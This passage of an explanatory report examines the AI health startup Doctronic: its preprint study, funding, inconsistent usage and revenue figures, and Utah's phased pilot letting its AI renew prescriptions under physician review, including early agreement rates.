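The study does not appear to have been peer-reviewed, meaning assessed by independent experts for a journal before publication. Pavelle told AlleyWatch in October 2025 that the research was peer-reviewed, but the paper is a preprint, which its authors posted online themselves. Its record lists a single version, from June 2025, and no journal. The authors thanked "external reviewers" for questioning how they classified errors, but comments from outside readers are not the same as a journal's peer review. Another version of *Toward the Autonomous AI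 Doctor*, also a preprint, omits the first version's claim that the AI sometimes outperformed clinicians.

Retellings of the study contain other mistakes. Frontlines.io dated it to July 2024, eight months before the visits took place, and called it third-party validated. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025) claims that the evaluators "didn't know which notes came from which source", but the physician who reviewed the disagreements did know. It also credits researchers from UCSF, though Oskowitz is the only author with a UCSF affiliation, and calls the 81% "accuracy" despite the paper's warning. Doctronic updated the page in July 2026 without correcting these points.

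Lightspeed compared Doctronic's results with an accuracy of 50–55% for ordinary language models, without giving a source. Doctronic's figure is an agreement rate, so it isn't comparable to an accuracy rate. General medical AI has also improved since then. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex simulated cases, in a study the company published in *Science* in October 2026.

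### What the study says about renewing prescriptions

The study convinced Pavelle and Oskowitz that their AI could renew prescriptions safely, and it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). But the study tested how well the AI diagnosed patients, most of whom had new complaints. Renewal is a different task because the patient already has a diagnosis and a medicine. The AI has to find out whether the patient is still taking the medicine, whether the dose has changed, whether side effects or new drugs have made it unsafe, and whether a blood test is overdue.

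Hayat and colleagues measured none of this. Few of their patients came in mainly about a condition that requires taking tablets for years. The AI's main diagnosis was high blood pressure in nine cases and an underactive thyroid in five. Harm from a bad renewal might also take months to appear, and the study would miss it because it had no follow-up.

The study is still somewhat relevant to renewals, because it suggests that the AI can hold a medical conversation and turn it into a usable note, and a renewal requires some of the same skills. A renewal may also be easier than a diagnosis. N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he didn't consider a renewal "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". If he is right, the AI could handle renewals well, but confirming that would require data on renewals.

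The study didn't test one part of the renewal system. Pavelle told Frontlines.io that the language model decides whether a renewal is safe, but ordinary software with fixed rules writes the renewal after checking that the prescription exists and that the dose and schedule are correct. This software is a good safeguard against the AI inventing a prescription or a user tricking it into changing a dose. It wouldn't help if the AI wrongly decided that a patient could safely keep taking a drug they had really been prescribed.

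Pavelle said in October 2025 that Doctronic would keep publishing peer-reviewed research on its accuracy. Since then, the main evidence has come from the Utah pilot. TechTarget reported that physicians in the pilot agreed with the AI's renewal recommendations in most of the cases they reviewed.

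## Who has invested in Doctronic, and how fast has it grown?

Doctronic has raised more than $65 million from venture capital firms in three rounds. The company says that nearly 3 million people had used its AI by July 2026, and that its annualized revenue was at least $10 million that March. The revenue claim is consistent with the number of physician visits it reports. The usage figures are harder to interpret because Doctronic has counted chats, people and website visitors at different times without labeling them consistently.

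### The three funding rounds

| Round | Date | Amount | Led by | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Spring 2025 | $5 million | Union Square Ventures | Tusk Ventures, HF0 |
| Series A | September 2025 | $20 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Union Square Ventures, Tusk Ventures, Mantis, Seven Stars, DVC, and individuals including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li |
| Series B | March 2026 | $40 million | Abstract and Lightspeed | Union Square Ventures, Tusk Ventures, Mantis, Seven Stars, Wittington Ventures |

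The funding amounts are the best-supported numbers in this section, because investors announced some of them too. The date of the seed round is less certain. Pavelle told AlleyWatch that Union Square Ventures led it in February 2025, Business Insider reported it that April in *Check out the exclusive 11-slide pitch deck startup Doctronic used* (2025), and the research firm Sacra dates it to May in its profile *Doctronic*. Doctronic announced the Series B as its third round in less than 12 months, which is true counting from the April report but not from February.

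Pavelle also told AlleyWatch that Lightspeed "preempted" the Series A, meaning it offered to invest before Doctronic had sought funding for the round. Investors do this when they expect competition for a deal.

Doctronic hasn't announced another round since March, and it hasn't disclosed a valuation for any round. Calculating a valuation from the amount raised requires knowing what share of the company investors received. The $40 million Series B would value Doctronic at $400 million if investors got 10% of the company, but at $160 million if they got 25%.

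The company said the Series B would pay for more partnerships with hospitals and insurers and for a move into children's care. Four months later it bought Summer Health for an undisclosed price. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that he expected more acquisitions over the following 12 to 24 months, as well as a new behavioral health program.

### Why investors say they backed it

Lightspeed gave the most detailed explanation for investing in a post about Doctronic. It wrote that over 100 million Americans lack easy access to primary care, and that many turn to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can't refer them to someone who can prescribe. Doctronic has both a chatbot and physicians. Lightspeed also invested because it expected "regulation and reimbursement" to evolve in favor of AI care. Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic about five weeks after the post.

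Union Square Ventures looks for large markets under pressure from new technology. It imagined care so cheap that people would consult doctors as part of their daily routine, instead of one to four times a year. Oskowitz similarly said in his March interview, according to TBPN Digest's summary, that there could be 10 to 100 times as many medical consultations if getting one took no effort.

Pavelle thinks investors also liked the health record that Doctronic keeps for registered users, because it creates "switching costs". A patient whose history is already in Doctronic has a reason not to move to a competitor.

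Sacra was more cautious about that advantage, warning that medical chatbots are getting easier to build, so Apple, Microsoft or OpenAI could offer something similar to far more people. Doctronic is somewhat exposed because its system uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, either of which could become a competitor. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, so it may do well even if most of the profit goes to Doctronic's suppliers.

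In Doctronic's Series B announcement, Ramtin Naimi, a partner at the investor Abstract, said the Utah program had "validated their clinical rigor". That was premature, because the renewal service had been running for only about three months, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and the state's agreement was not an endorsement.

All of these firms own part of Doctronic and gain if customers, regulators and later investors think well of it. The media contact on the Series B announcement had an email address at Tusk, so that investor also seems to have helped with Doctronic's publicity.

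But investors usually see accounts that the public can't. Lightspeed had been a shareholder for six months when it put in more money, so it presumably liked what it had seen. That is some evidence that the business was growing, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the medical care, which is harder to judge from accounts.

### What Doctronic has said about its growth

Most of the usage figures come from funding announcements and interviews with the founders. Doctronic (2025) gave one set when it announced the Series A. Another comes from TBPN Digest's *Doctronic CEO* (2026), a talk show website's summary of an interview with Oskowitz. The startup directory Founder Lodge carried a company blurb in its listing *Doctronic*. The names for the units keep changing, so the table uses the original ones.

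| Date | Total use of the AI | Total people | Weekly use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 5 million "chats" in a year | – | About 50,000 "people" | Business Insider |
| Spring 2025 | 10 million "medical conversations" in a year | – | Over 50,000 "medical visits" | Union Square Ventures |
| September 2025 | 15 million "medical conversations" | Over 1 million "unique users" | Over 50,000 "visits" | Doctronic |
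| January 2026 | 20 million "AI medical consultations" | 2 million "patients" | – | TBPN Digest |
| March 2026 | Over 24 million "AI-doctor visits" | "Millions" | Over 300,000 "unique weekly visitors" | *Doctronic* (total use); Doctronic (the rest) |
| July 2026 | 30 million "AI human interactions" | Nearly 3 million "unique users" | – | Fierce Healthcare |

The two spring 2025 totals may both be right. The 5 million figure comes from the pitch deck Doctronic used to raise its seed round, so it is older than Union Square Ventures' announcement of that round.

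Other differences are harder to explain. Doctronic described the 15 million conversations in September 2025 as its total to date, but Lightspeed wrote on the same day that they had all taken place "in just the past year". Both can be true only if hardly anyone used the service in its first year. A month later, Pavelle told AlleyWatch that Doctronic was handling "tens of millions of consults with millions of users", well above the company's own totals at the time. In January 2026, National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026) reported that the company claimed only more than 14 million chats, perhaps because the article drew on older material. Doctronic (2026) says its 30 million "health encounters" took place in the past two years, although the service was nearly three years old.

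Each of these could be a hasty mistake, but together they suggest that the company doesn't have one carefully maintained count that everybody quotes.

### Conversations, visits and visitors are different things

In September 2025 Doctronic reported 15 million conversations and 50,000 weekly visits. At 50,000 visits a week, the service would have had 5.2 million visits in its first two years. The real total was probably lower, since a new service likely had fewer visits at the start. Unless the weekly figure was badly out of date, there must have been at least about three conversations per visit.

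The figure of 50,000 for weekly use may well have been out of date. Pavelle was already using it in April, and the company still used it in its announcement five months later. Either weekly use had stopped growing, which is hard to reconcile with the other claims, or nobody had updated the number.

The "50,000+ medical visits weekly" in Union Square Ventures' post must mostly describe people using the free AI or the website. The word "visits" is ambiguous because Doctronic also sells video visits with physicians. At $39 each, 50,000 video visits a week would have brought in about $101 million a year, far more than Doctronic has ever claimed.

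The 300,000 figure from March 2026 has a similar problem. Doctronic described it as "weekly users" in the headline but "unique weekly visitors" in the text. A unique visitor usually means a browser or device that opened the site at least once during the week. Someone who finds a Doctronic health article through Google, reads it and leaves could be counted without ever talking to the AI, and one person with a phone and a laptop could be counted twice.

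Doctronic's total number of users rose by about 1 million between January and July 2026, or about 34,000 a week. With 300,000 visitors a week, that is roughly one new user for every nine visitors. The other eight may have been existing users coming back or people who never started a chat. Doctronic hasn't said how many were in each group.

Doctronic can't easily count its users, because people can use the AI without giving a name. It may be able to recognize a returning browser, but it can't always tell when the same person comes back on a different device. Its count of "unique users" is probably an estimate, and the company hasn't explained its method.

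The number of conversations also doesn't equal the number of patients with new medical problems. Oskowitz said in his March interview that users routinely turn to the AI 10 times a day. A person who did that every day would have 3,650 conversations a year, if Doctronic counts each one separately, and a thousand such people would have 3.65 million. The average of about 10 conversations per user in July 2026 could therefore come from a small group of very frequent users and a large group who tried the AI once.

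### How fast has use of the AI grown?

Doctronic's running totals are more useful than its weekly figures, if "conversations", "consultations" and "interactions" all mean the same thing. The total rose from 15 million conversations in mid-September 2025 to 20 million in early January 2026, or about 310,000 a week, and then to 30 million by late July, or about 340,000 a week.

Conversations per week grew by only about a tenth between the two periods, although the totals are rounded and the true increase could be as much as half. The sixfold difference between 50,000 weekly visits in September and 300,000 weekly visitors in March probably comes more from the change of unit and an old starting figure than from new users, since weekly conversations can't have grown that much over those months.

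Pavelle expected faster growth. In October 2025 he told AlleyWatch that the company would reach 30 million AI consultations within six months "pretty easily". The blurb on Founder Lodge listed 24 million in the spring, and Oskowitz gave the 30 million figure in July, about three months after Pavelle's target date. Pavelle also forecast 50,000 visits with human doctors for the same six months, but the company hasn't published a number that would show whether it reached that.

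### What the revenue claim implies

Doctronic said in March 2026 that it had "grown 15x to 8-figure annualized revenue" since closing its Series A less than six months earlier. Eight figures means $10 million to just under $100 million. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled to a full year, so a company that earns about $833,000 in one month can claim $10 million.

Here is what $10 million would mean if all of it came from video visits at $39:

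- $10 million ÷ $39 ≈ 256,000 visits a year
- 256,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 4,900 visits a week
- 4,900 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 1.6% of weekly visitors

So fewer than 2 in 100 visitors would see a physician in a given week. This assumes that revenue was at the bottom of the eight-figure range, that every patient paid full price and booked at most one visit that week, and that 300,000 was a typical week's traffic. The first assumption is reasonable, since DistilINFO's *Doctronic Raises $40M to Power AI Healthcare* reported, without giving a source, that the company was on track for more than $10 million of revenue in 2026.

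The second assumption is certainly wrong to some degree, because Doctronic also bills insurers and sells its AI to employers, health plans and hospitals. If half the revenue came from those contracts, the other half would require only about 2,500 visits a week. If insurance raised the average payment to $78, the full $10 million would also require about 2,500 visits a week. Higher total revenue would raise these estimates.

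Oskowitz's July figure of "tens of thousands" of physician visits a month fits the simple version quite well. At the low end, 20,000 visits a month at $39 each come to $9.4 million a year. Both claims come from the company, so neither independently confirms the other, but they are consistent, unlike some of the usage figures.

The fifteenfold growth started from a low base. If Doctronic's annualized revenue reached $10 million, it was about $670,000 six months earlier, the equivalent of roughly 330 visits a week at $39 each. The small base is not surprising, because Doctronic had been selling physician visits for less than a year. The growth is still impressive, but growing fifteenfold again from $10 million would be much harder.

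Doctronic would also have taken in far less than $10 million over those months. If its monthly revenue grew at a steady 57% a month, it would multiply by 15 in six months, from about $56,000 to $833,000. The six-month total would be about $2.1 million.

None of this shows whether Doctronic makes a profit. Revenue is what customers pay, before subtracting the cost of doctors, AI suppliers and staff, and the company hasn't published a profit or loss.

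### Do patients come back?

Doctronic's March announcement contained two versions of its claim about returning patients. In the main text, the company said it had nearly tripled its "repeat patient rate", but Oskowitz was quoted as saying that "monthly repeat physician visits have nearly tripled". A rate is a share of patients, whereas the number of repeat visits can triple at a fast-growing company even if the share of patients who return stays the same.

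Suppose Doctronic started with 100 physician visits a month, 20 of them by returning patients, and visits grew fifteenfold along with revenue, to 1,500. If the number of repeat visits only tripled, there would be 60 of them, and their share would have fallen from 20% to 4%. That would be unremarkable, since a company with many new customers has had little time to see them again. If the share itself grew that much, it would have risen to nearly 60%, which would be excellent. Visits may have grown more slowly than revenue, in which case the 4% figure would be higher, but the announcement doesn't include the figures needed to tell whether the number or the share tripled.

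Separately, Pavelle claimed in September 2025 that nearly half of the people using the AI return within a week. They may return because they like it, because they are still ill, or to finish the same chat.

He has also cited a net promoter score "in the high 60s". This common measure of customer satisfaction is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who probably wouldn't, so it ranges from −100 to 100. A score in the high 60s is very good, but Pavelle didn't say how many people answered the survey or whether they had used the free AI or paid for a physician. People who left disappointed after one chat may never have received the survey.

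### What would settle these questions

Every figure here for users, conversations, revenue and repeat visits appears to come from Doctronic. News coverage adds little confirmation. For example, Healthcare Innovation's *AI Healthcare Platform Doctronic Raises Funding to Expand Access and Services* (2025) attributes its usage numbers to the company's press release. The investors' posts contain the same kinds of numbers, sometimes with a different time period.

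As a private company, Doctronic doesn't have to publish its accounts, and startups commonly announce only their most flattering numbers. But it could clear up most of the confusion with a short monthly table. The table would need to show how many people completed a chat with the AI (and what counts as "completed"), how many of them then saw a physician, and how many of those patients had seen a Doctronic physician before.

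The most useful revenue disclosure would be an audited total for the year, split between patients, insurers and contracts. That would show whether Doctronic is mainly a telehealth practice with a popular free chatbot, or whether hospitals and employers have started paying for the AI itself.

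## How does an AI renewal work in Utah?

A Utah resident who has run out of a medicine can ask Doctronic's AI to renew the prescription online. The AI checks the patient's identity and what they have been taking, asks about their health, and either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a physician. In Phase 1, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but the agreement with the state lets the company drop that step later. The AI can do this without the patient's medical records. Most of a memorandum from the Office is about whether that should change.

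### How the deal came about

Doctronic approached Utah, partly because of the state's "mature" sandbox. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that state officials were also "really data-driven" and easy to work with.

In its proposal, the company called renewals an "ideal starting point" because they take up a lot of clinicians' time and suit what its AI can already do. It argued that routine refills carry less risk than other care and should face less regulatory scrutiny. It also pointed out that all but five Utah counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas, so patients there may wait weeks or drive a long way for a renewal.

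### What the agreement requires

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has posted its agreement with the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic, LLC. The 12-month term began on October 24, 2025, when the last party signed. The service launched publicly in January 2026, so the first term covered only about ten months of renewals.

Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months if it applied at least 30 days before the term ended. The Office doesn't appear to have published an extension, but the pilot seems to have continued. On December 1, 2026, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* described it as still running under a mitigation agreement.

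Most of the legal relief concerns unlicensed practice, telehealth, and the discipline of physicians who put their names on renewals. A smaller exemption covers medical records. Telehealth providers in Utah normally have to keep a record for each patient and make it available to them, but Doctronic's AI doesn't. The company promised to log every decision the AI makes, but the telehealth law wouldn't entitle patients to see that log.

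In return, Doctronic has to send the Office a monthly report containing:

- the number of requests the AI accepted and the number it denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed
- complaints from users
- trends that the company's physicians have noticed
- a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with personal details removed

The company must also report any harm from a renewal of which it "becomes aware". It can complete the monthly reports without checking on patients afterwards, so harm could go unreported if nobody tells the company. The proposal includes an annual review of clinical outcomes, but only in Phase 3. A final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end.

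The reporting rules have already changed somewhat. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and had agreed with Doctronic to focus on safety data first and on economic and public health data later.

Either Doctronic or the Office can end the agreement at any time. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan isn't good enough, the agreement becomes void and the licensing division can take action against the company as it normally could. The agreement also ends if Utah changes a relevant law and the parties can't agree on new terms.

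### The three phases

The agreement sets out how much a physician checks at each stage:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | How often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | Also how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
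| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Also patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy |

Other descriptions don't match this. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians review the first 250 decisions "in each drug class", and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gave a similar account in November. Doctronic's list sorts its medicines into nine classes, so physicians could have to check up to 2,250 renewals in advance, instead of those for 250 patients.

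The signed text refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and doesn't divide them by class. However, it allows the Office's director to change the proposal in writing, and the Office doesn't appear to have published any such change.

The pilot's progress fits the stricter version better. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarized. Those requests probably came from at least 250 people, yet physicians were still reviewing every renewal around August. Spread over nine classes, fewer than 600 renewals average fewer than 67 per class, well short of 250.

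Most likely, the contract sets a minimum of 250 patients overall and Doctronic has been following a stricter rule for each class. Alternatively, the company or the Office may have chosen to stay in Phase 1 longer.

Sources also disagree about how many cases are reviewed in Phase 2. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check a 10% sample. The agreement requires physicians to review all decisions for those 1,000 patients, as Nonalgorithmic also reported. The 10% figure looks like the upper end of the Phase 3 range. Without a published amendment, the signed agreement is the more reliable source.

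The agreement lists "benchmarks", such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no targets that the AI must meet before moving to the next phase. It would therefore allow the pilot to advance after 250 patients even if physicians had often disagreed with the AI. But the Office could threaten to end the agreement, which gives it a lot of influence over the timing. In July, the Associated Press story on ABC News reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon.

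In November 2026 the Office posted a draft law on clinical AI with a stricter definition of review. A "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the individual result before it reaches the patient. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft expressly excludes checking a sample and checking afterwards, the methods used in Phases 2 and 3. Under the draft, Doctronic would need a mitigation agreement to run those phases.

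### Which medicines the AI can renew

The list attached to the agreement, called a formulary, contains 192 medicines. Doctronic sorted them into these classes:

| Class | Medicines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Ibuprofen, albuterol for asthma |
| Heart and circulation | 42 | Lisinopril for blood pressure, atorvastatin for cholesterol |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole for acid reflux, vitamin D |
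| Mental health and brain health | 21 | Sertraline for depression, donepezil for dementia |
| Women's health | 15 | Birth control, estradiol for menopause |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin for diabetes, levothyroxine for the thyroid |
| Eyes | 8 | Latanoprost for glaucoma |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin for an enlarged prostate |
| Blood clotting | 5 | Apixaban, clopidogrel |

Many are long-term medicines, but the list also includes cough remedies, melatonin and other products that people can buy without a prescription.

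The Office usually rounds the number of medicines to 190, while Fierce Healthcare put it at 191. The figures may differ because the state removed a drug after the pilot began. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, lists "one drug removed from formulary" among the changes to the pilot. The slides don't name the drug, but the Office had proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Doctors have objected to several other medicines that remain on the list.

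The AI can authorize a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pavelle said Doctronic also left out all injectables, including insulin and injected weight-loss drugs, for safety. He hopes to add some of them if the system proves safe.

Patients can renew through the AI only a certain number of times before they have to see a clinician in person or by telehealth. That number depends on the medicine, and the agreement doesn't specify it.

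### One renewal, step by step

Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and lives in rural Utah. She takes a 20 mg tablet of lisinopril every day for high blood pressure, and her prescription has no refills left.

She goes to Doctronic's website, confirms that she lives in Utah and chooses lisinopril from the list. Before the AI discusses the prescription, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share her information, and how to complain to the Office. She must acknowledge this before continuing. She also creates a free account, since she can't use this service anonymously.

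Next, she proves her identity through an outside company. The proposal named CLEAR and ID.me as likely choices. Services like these usually ask for a selfie and a photo of an identity document, then compare the faces. The check is partly meant to stop someone from opening several accounts to collect extra medicine.

Ruth then photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The AI reads the medicine, dose and instructions, and checks that the name on the label matches her identity. If it can't read the label or match the name, it tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. So a blurred photo or a recent change of surname could end the process without a physician seeing her request.

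If the label is fine, Doctronic checks that the bottle shows Ruth's latest prescription by requesting her dispensing record from Surescripts, a network that carries prescription information between pharmacies and prescribers. If a doctor has since changed her dose to 10 mg, her renewal request goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

Medical Economics reported in January that Doctronic also charges $4 per renewal, which the company said covered identity verification and retrieving records. Nonalgorithmic gave the same price in November. The agreement doesn't mention a $4 fee, and it says patients will pay nothing to create an account or verify their identity, so charging for identity checks seems to conflict with its terms. Ruth pays for the tablets separately at the pharmacy.

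The AI now asks about her health. The agreement lists eight things it must cover, which for Ruth might work out like this:

1. **The medicine:** whether she really takes one 20 mg tablet by mouth each day.
2. **The reason for it:** whether it is for high blood pressure or something else, such as heart failure.
3. **Whether it works:** what her recent blood pressure readings were, if she has any.
4. **Side effects:** whether she has a dry cough, dizziness or swelling of the lips or face.
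5. **Other medicines:** what else she takes, including supplements.
6. **Changes in her health:** whether she has a new illness, and whether she has had the blood tests she needs.
7. **Allergies:** whether she has any new ones.
8. **Symptoms:** whether anything suggests that her blood pressure is too high or too low.

The check for drug interactions depends on both Ruth's answers and her dispensing record. Spironolactone can raise potassium to a dangerous level when taken with lisinopril, but if another doctor had prescribed it, the record should show it. Large amounts of ibuprofen taken with lisinopril may harm the kidneys. If Ruth bought the ibuprofen at a supermarket, the check would miss it unless she mentioned it.

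The AI then compares everything with its clinical guidelines and decides whether to recommend a renewal. In Phase 1, a Utah-licensed physician reviews that recommendation. If the physician agrees, the prescription goes to the pharmacy Ruth has chosen, with a notice that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can fill it or contact a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong.

In Phase 2, Ruth would get the tablets first and a physician would check the decision later. The agreement doesn't set a deadline for that check, so she might have been taking them for some time before the physician found a mistake. In Phase 3, a physician probably wouldn't review any of her renewals in a given year. If she renewed four times a year and physicians reviewed a random 10% of renewals, there would be about a one-in-three chance that they would review at least one of hers (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Doctronic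 also promised a review of every conversation, but by a language model rather than a physician.

### What sends a request to a human

The agreement's most specific trigger for escalation is a changed prescription. The AI must also escalate a case that falls outside its guidelines, raises a safety concern, contains conflicting information, or is too complex for its "predetermined safety thresholds". If Ruth reported a swollen face, for example, the AI should escalate her case, because lisinopril can cause a reaction that closes the airway. The agreement doesn't list the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what blood pressure reading would be too high or which drug combinations the AI would accept.

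Ruth can ask for a physician at any point, even if the AI flags no problem. According to Medical Economics, patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can get a free video visit. They can still get their medicine that way, but through an ordinary telehealth appointment rather than an automated renewal.

Someone has to be available to handle these cases. Doctronic told the state that its network had more than 100 physicians in Utah. Oskowitz later said the practice employed 50 doctors in total. Both could be true if the network includes doctors who work for the company occasionally, but then the larger figure would be a poor guide to how many are on duty.

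### What the AI can see

For a renewal, the AI can use the photographed label, the dispensing record and whatever the patient tells it. In its memorandum of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the dispensing record, which it called a "fill record", with a provider's electronic health record, which it called a "clinical narrative".

Ruth's dispensing record might show that she collected 90 lisinopril tablets in March, but not whether she took them or how they affected her blood pressure. Her EHR could contain blood pressure readings, kidney tests, diagnoses, allergies and notes from recent visits.

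The difference could matter if, for example, a blood test in April showed that Ruth's kidneys were getting worse and her doctor told her to stop taking lisinopril. The doctor's note would be in the EHR, but the old prescription might still look active in the dispensing record. If Ruth misunderstood or forgot the instruction, the AI would have no other way to find out. It asks whether she has had the right blood tests, but many patients know they had a test without knowing the result.

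Nonalgorithmic quotes four researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The physician review in Phase 1 may not solve this problem. Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If so, the physician would also lack any kidney test result that the AI didn't have.

Doctronic can get more information through TEFCA, the national exchange framework, which its other services already use to collect patients' records. The Office had to decide whether to require this before a prescription could be renewed.

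### The Office's three options

Under Option A, the strictest choice, the AI could renew a prescription only if Doctronic obtained the patient's EHR from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a new record. The patient would have to meet this requirement on the first or second visit to the platform.

Under Option B, Doctronic would have to recommend the same two steps, but the patient could refuse both and still get a renewal. The company would record the patient's reason, such as privacy or not having a previous doctor. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

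The Office recommended Option B for three main reasons. It thought a hard requirement would add only a little safety, because the formulary already left out the riskiest medicines and physicians were reviewing every renewal in Phase 1. It also argued that clinicians often work with incomplete records in ordinary care. Emergency departments may rely on Surescripts or the patient's memory, and telehealth companies routinely renew medicines for people whose records they don't have. Finally, the Office wanted to learn from the pilot, including why patients decline to share their records.

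The Office acknowledged a weakness in the second argument. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and usually prescribes for a short time, while someone with a chronic disease may take a medicine for years as their kidneys, blood pressure or other conditions change. The Office therefore conceded that missing information generally matters most in chronic care, the kind of care Doctronic's pilot is for.

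A bigger problem with the argument about the formulary is the Office's claim that the list excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". Earlier in the same memorandum, the Office explained that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and some blood pressure medicines, and liver tests to statins, and all of these drugs are on the list. The list also includes levothyroxine, which Nonalgorithmic notes needs blood tests to be used safely.

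The Office's proposals at the end of the memorandum also weaken its case. It wanted current laboratory results on file before Doctronic could continue renewing some blood thinners, and a physician visit at around day 90. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure medicine, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and another physician visit at day 90. These precautions are sensible, but they would impose a hard requirement on some of the medicines that the formulary had supposedly made safe enough without one.

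The Office's main argument against Option A was that a strict requirement could exclude the people most likely to benefit. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The concern is reasonable, since going without blood pressure medicine is also dangerous. But Option A would have let those patients book a free telehealth appointment instead. It would have excluded people who couldn't or wouldn't do either, and the Office had no estimate of how many there would be.

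At an appointment, the clinician could order new tests for Ruth, though this wouldn't recover her old results. The appointment would take more of her time and cost Doctronic more than a chat with the AI, which is a drawback for a service whose main attraction is convenience.

### What Utah adopted

The state changed the pilot, but it's not clear exactly how. The slides from the State of Utah's presentation to the medical board list "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" and "clarification of process on certain drugs" among the "pilot enhancements". Both match subjects in the memorandum, so the Office probably adopted Option B or something close to it. But the slides don't name an option or describe the new requirements, and the Office doesn't appear to have published an amended agreement.

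The word "requirements" is consistent with Option B, which would require Doctronic to offer the record search or the appointment, though it could also suggest something stricter than encouragement. If Utah adopted Option B, Ruth could still decline both and have the AI decide whether to renew her lisinopril based on the label, the dispensing record and her own answers.

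## What have the pilot's results shown?

Doctronic's physicians agreed with most of the AI's decisions in the pilot's first five months. About three months in, the Office had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Both findings rely mainly on information from the company and cover few renewals. From January through September 2026, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received. Volunteer clinicians have started checking the results for the state, but their findings don't appear to be public yet.

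### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. It shows how often Doctronic's own physicians agreed with the AI in Phase 1, which requires a physician to review every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both reported the percentages, but neither said how many requests they were based on. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small.

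The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, about the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed that 9%. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate.

The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, for reasons including complications and the need for new lab work. Physicians thought 69% of these escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

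Since each percentage has a different denominator, it helps to work out what would happen to 100 typical requests:

| What happened | Calculation | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 72 × 0.91 | 65.5 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second approved | 72 × 0.06 | 4.3 |
| Neither physician approved on the information available | 72 × 0.03 | 2.2 |
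| AI escalated, and the physician agreed | 28 × 0.69 | 19.3 |
| AI escalated, but the physician thought it overly cautious | 28 × 0.31 | 8.7 |

The AI and the first physician made the same decision in about 85 of the 100 cases (65.5 + 19.3). Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic. The 97% figure leaves out the escalated requests, where the physicians disagreed with the AI most often, and includes the second opinions.

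Without the sample size, it's hard to know how precise these rates are. If the AI recommended 100 renewals in those five months, the 91% would have a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points either way. With 300 renewals, the margin would be about 3.2 points. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so at a steady pace, the true number for those five months was probably no higher than about 330.

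### Why 91% became 97%

A second physician reviewed a renewal only if the first hadn't approved it, so the second review could raise the agreement figure but not lower it. To treat both outcomes equally, Doctronic would also have needed second opinions on renewals the first physician had approved.

The first physician held back on nine of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, and the second physician approved six of those nine. If second physicians had also reviewed the other 91 and been about as strict as the first, they would have held back on about six of them. By this rough estimate from the published rates, both physicians would have approved only about 85 of the 100.

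So the same reviews could produce three different agreement rates:

- **97%** if one approval out of two is enough
- **91%** if only the first physician counts
- **about 85%** if both physicians have to approve

The second review exists because physicians can be expected to disagree, according to Fierce Healthcare's account of the data. One doctor may want a recent kidney test before renewing a blood pressure tablet, while another accepts last year's. If every such request counted as a mistake by the AI, the agreement rate would partly measure how cautious the first doctor was.

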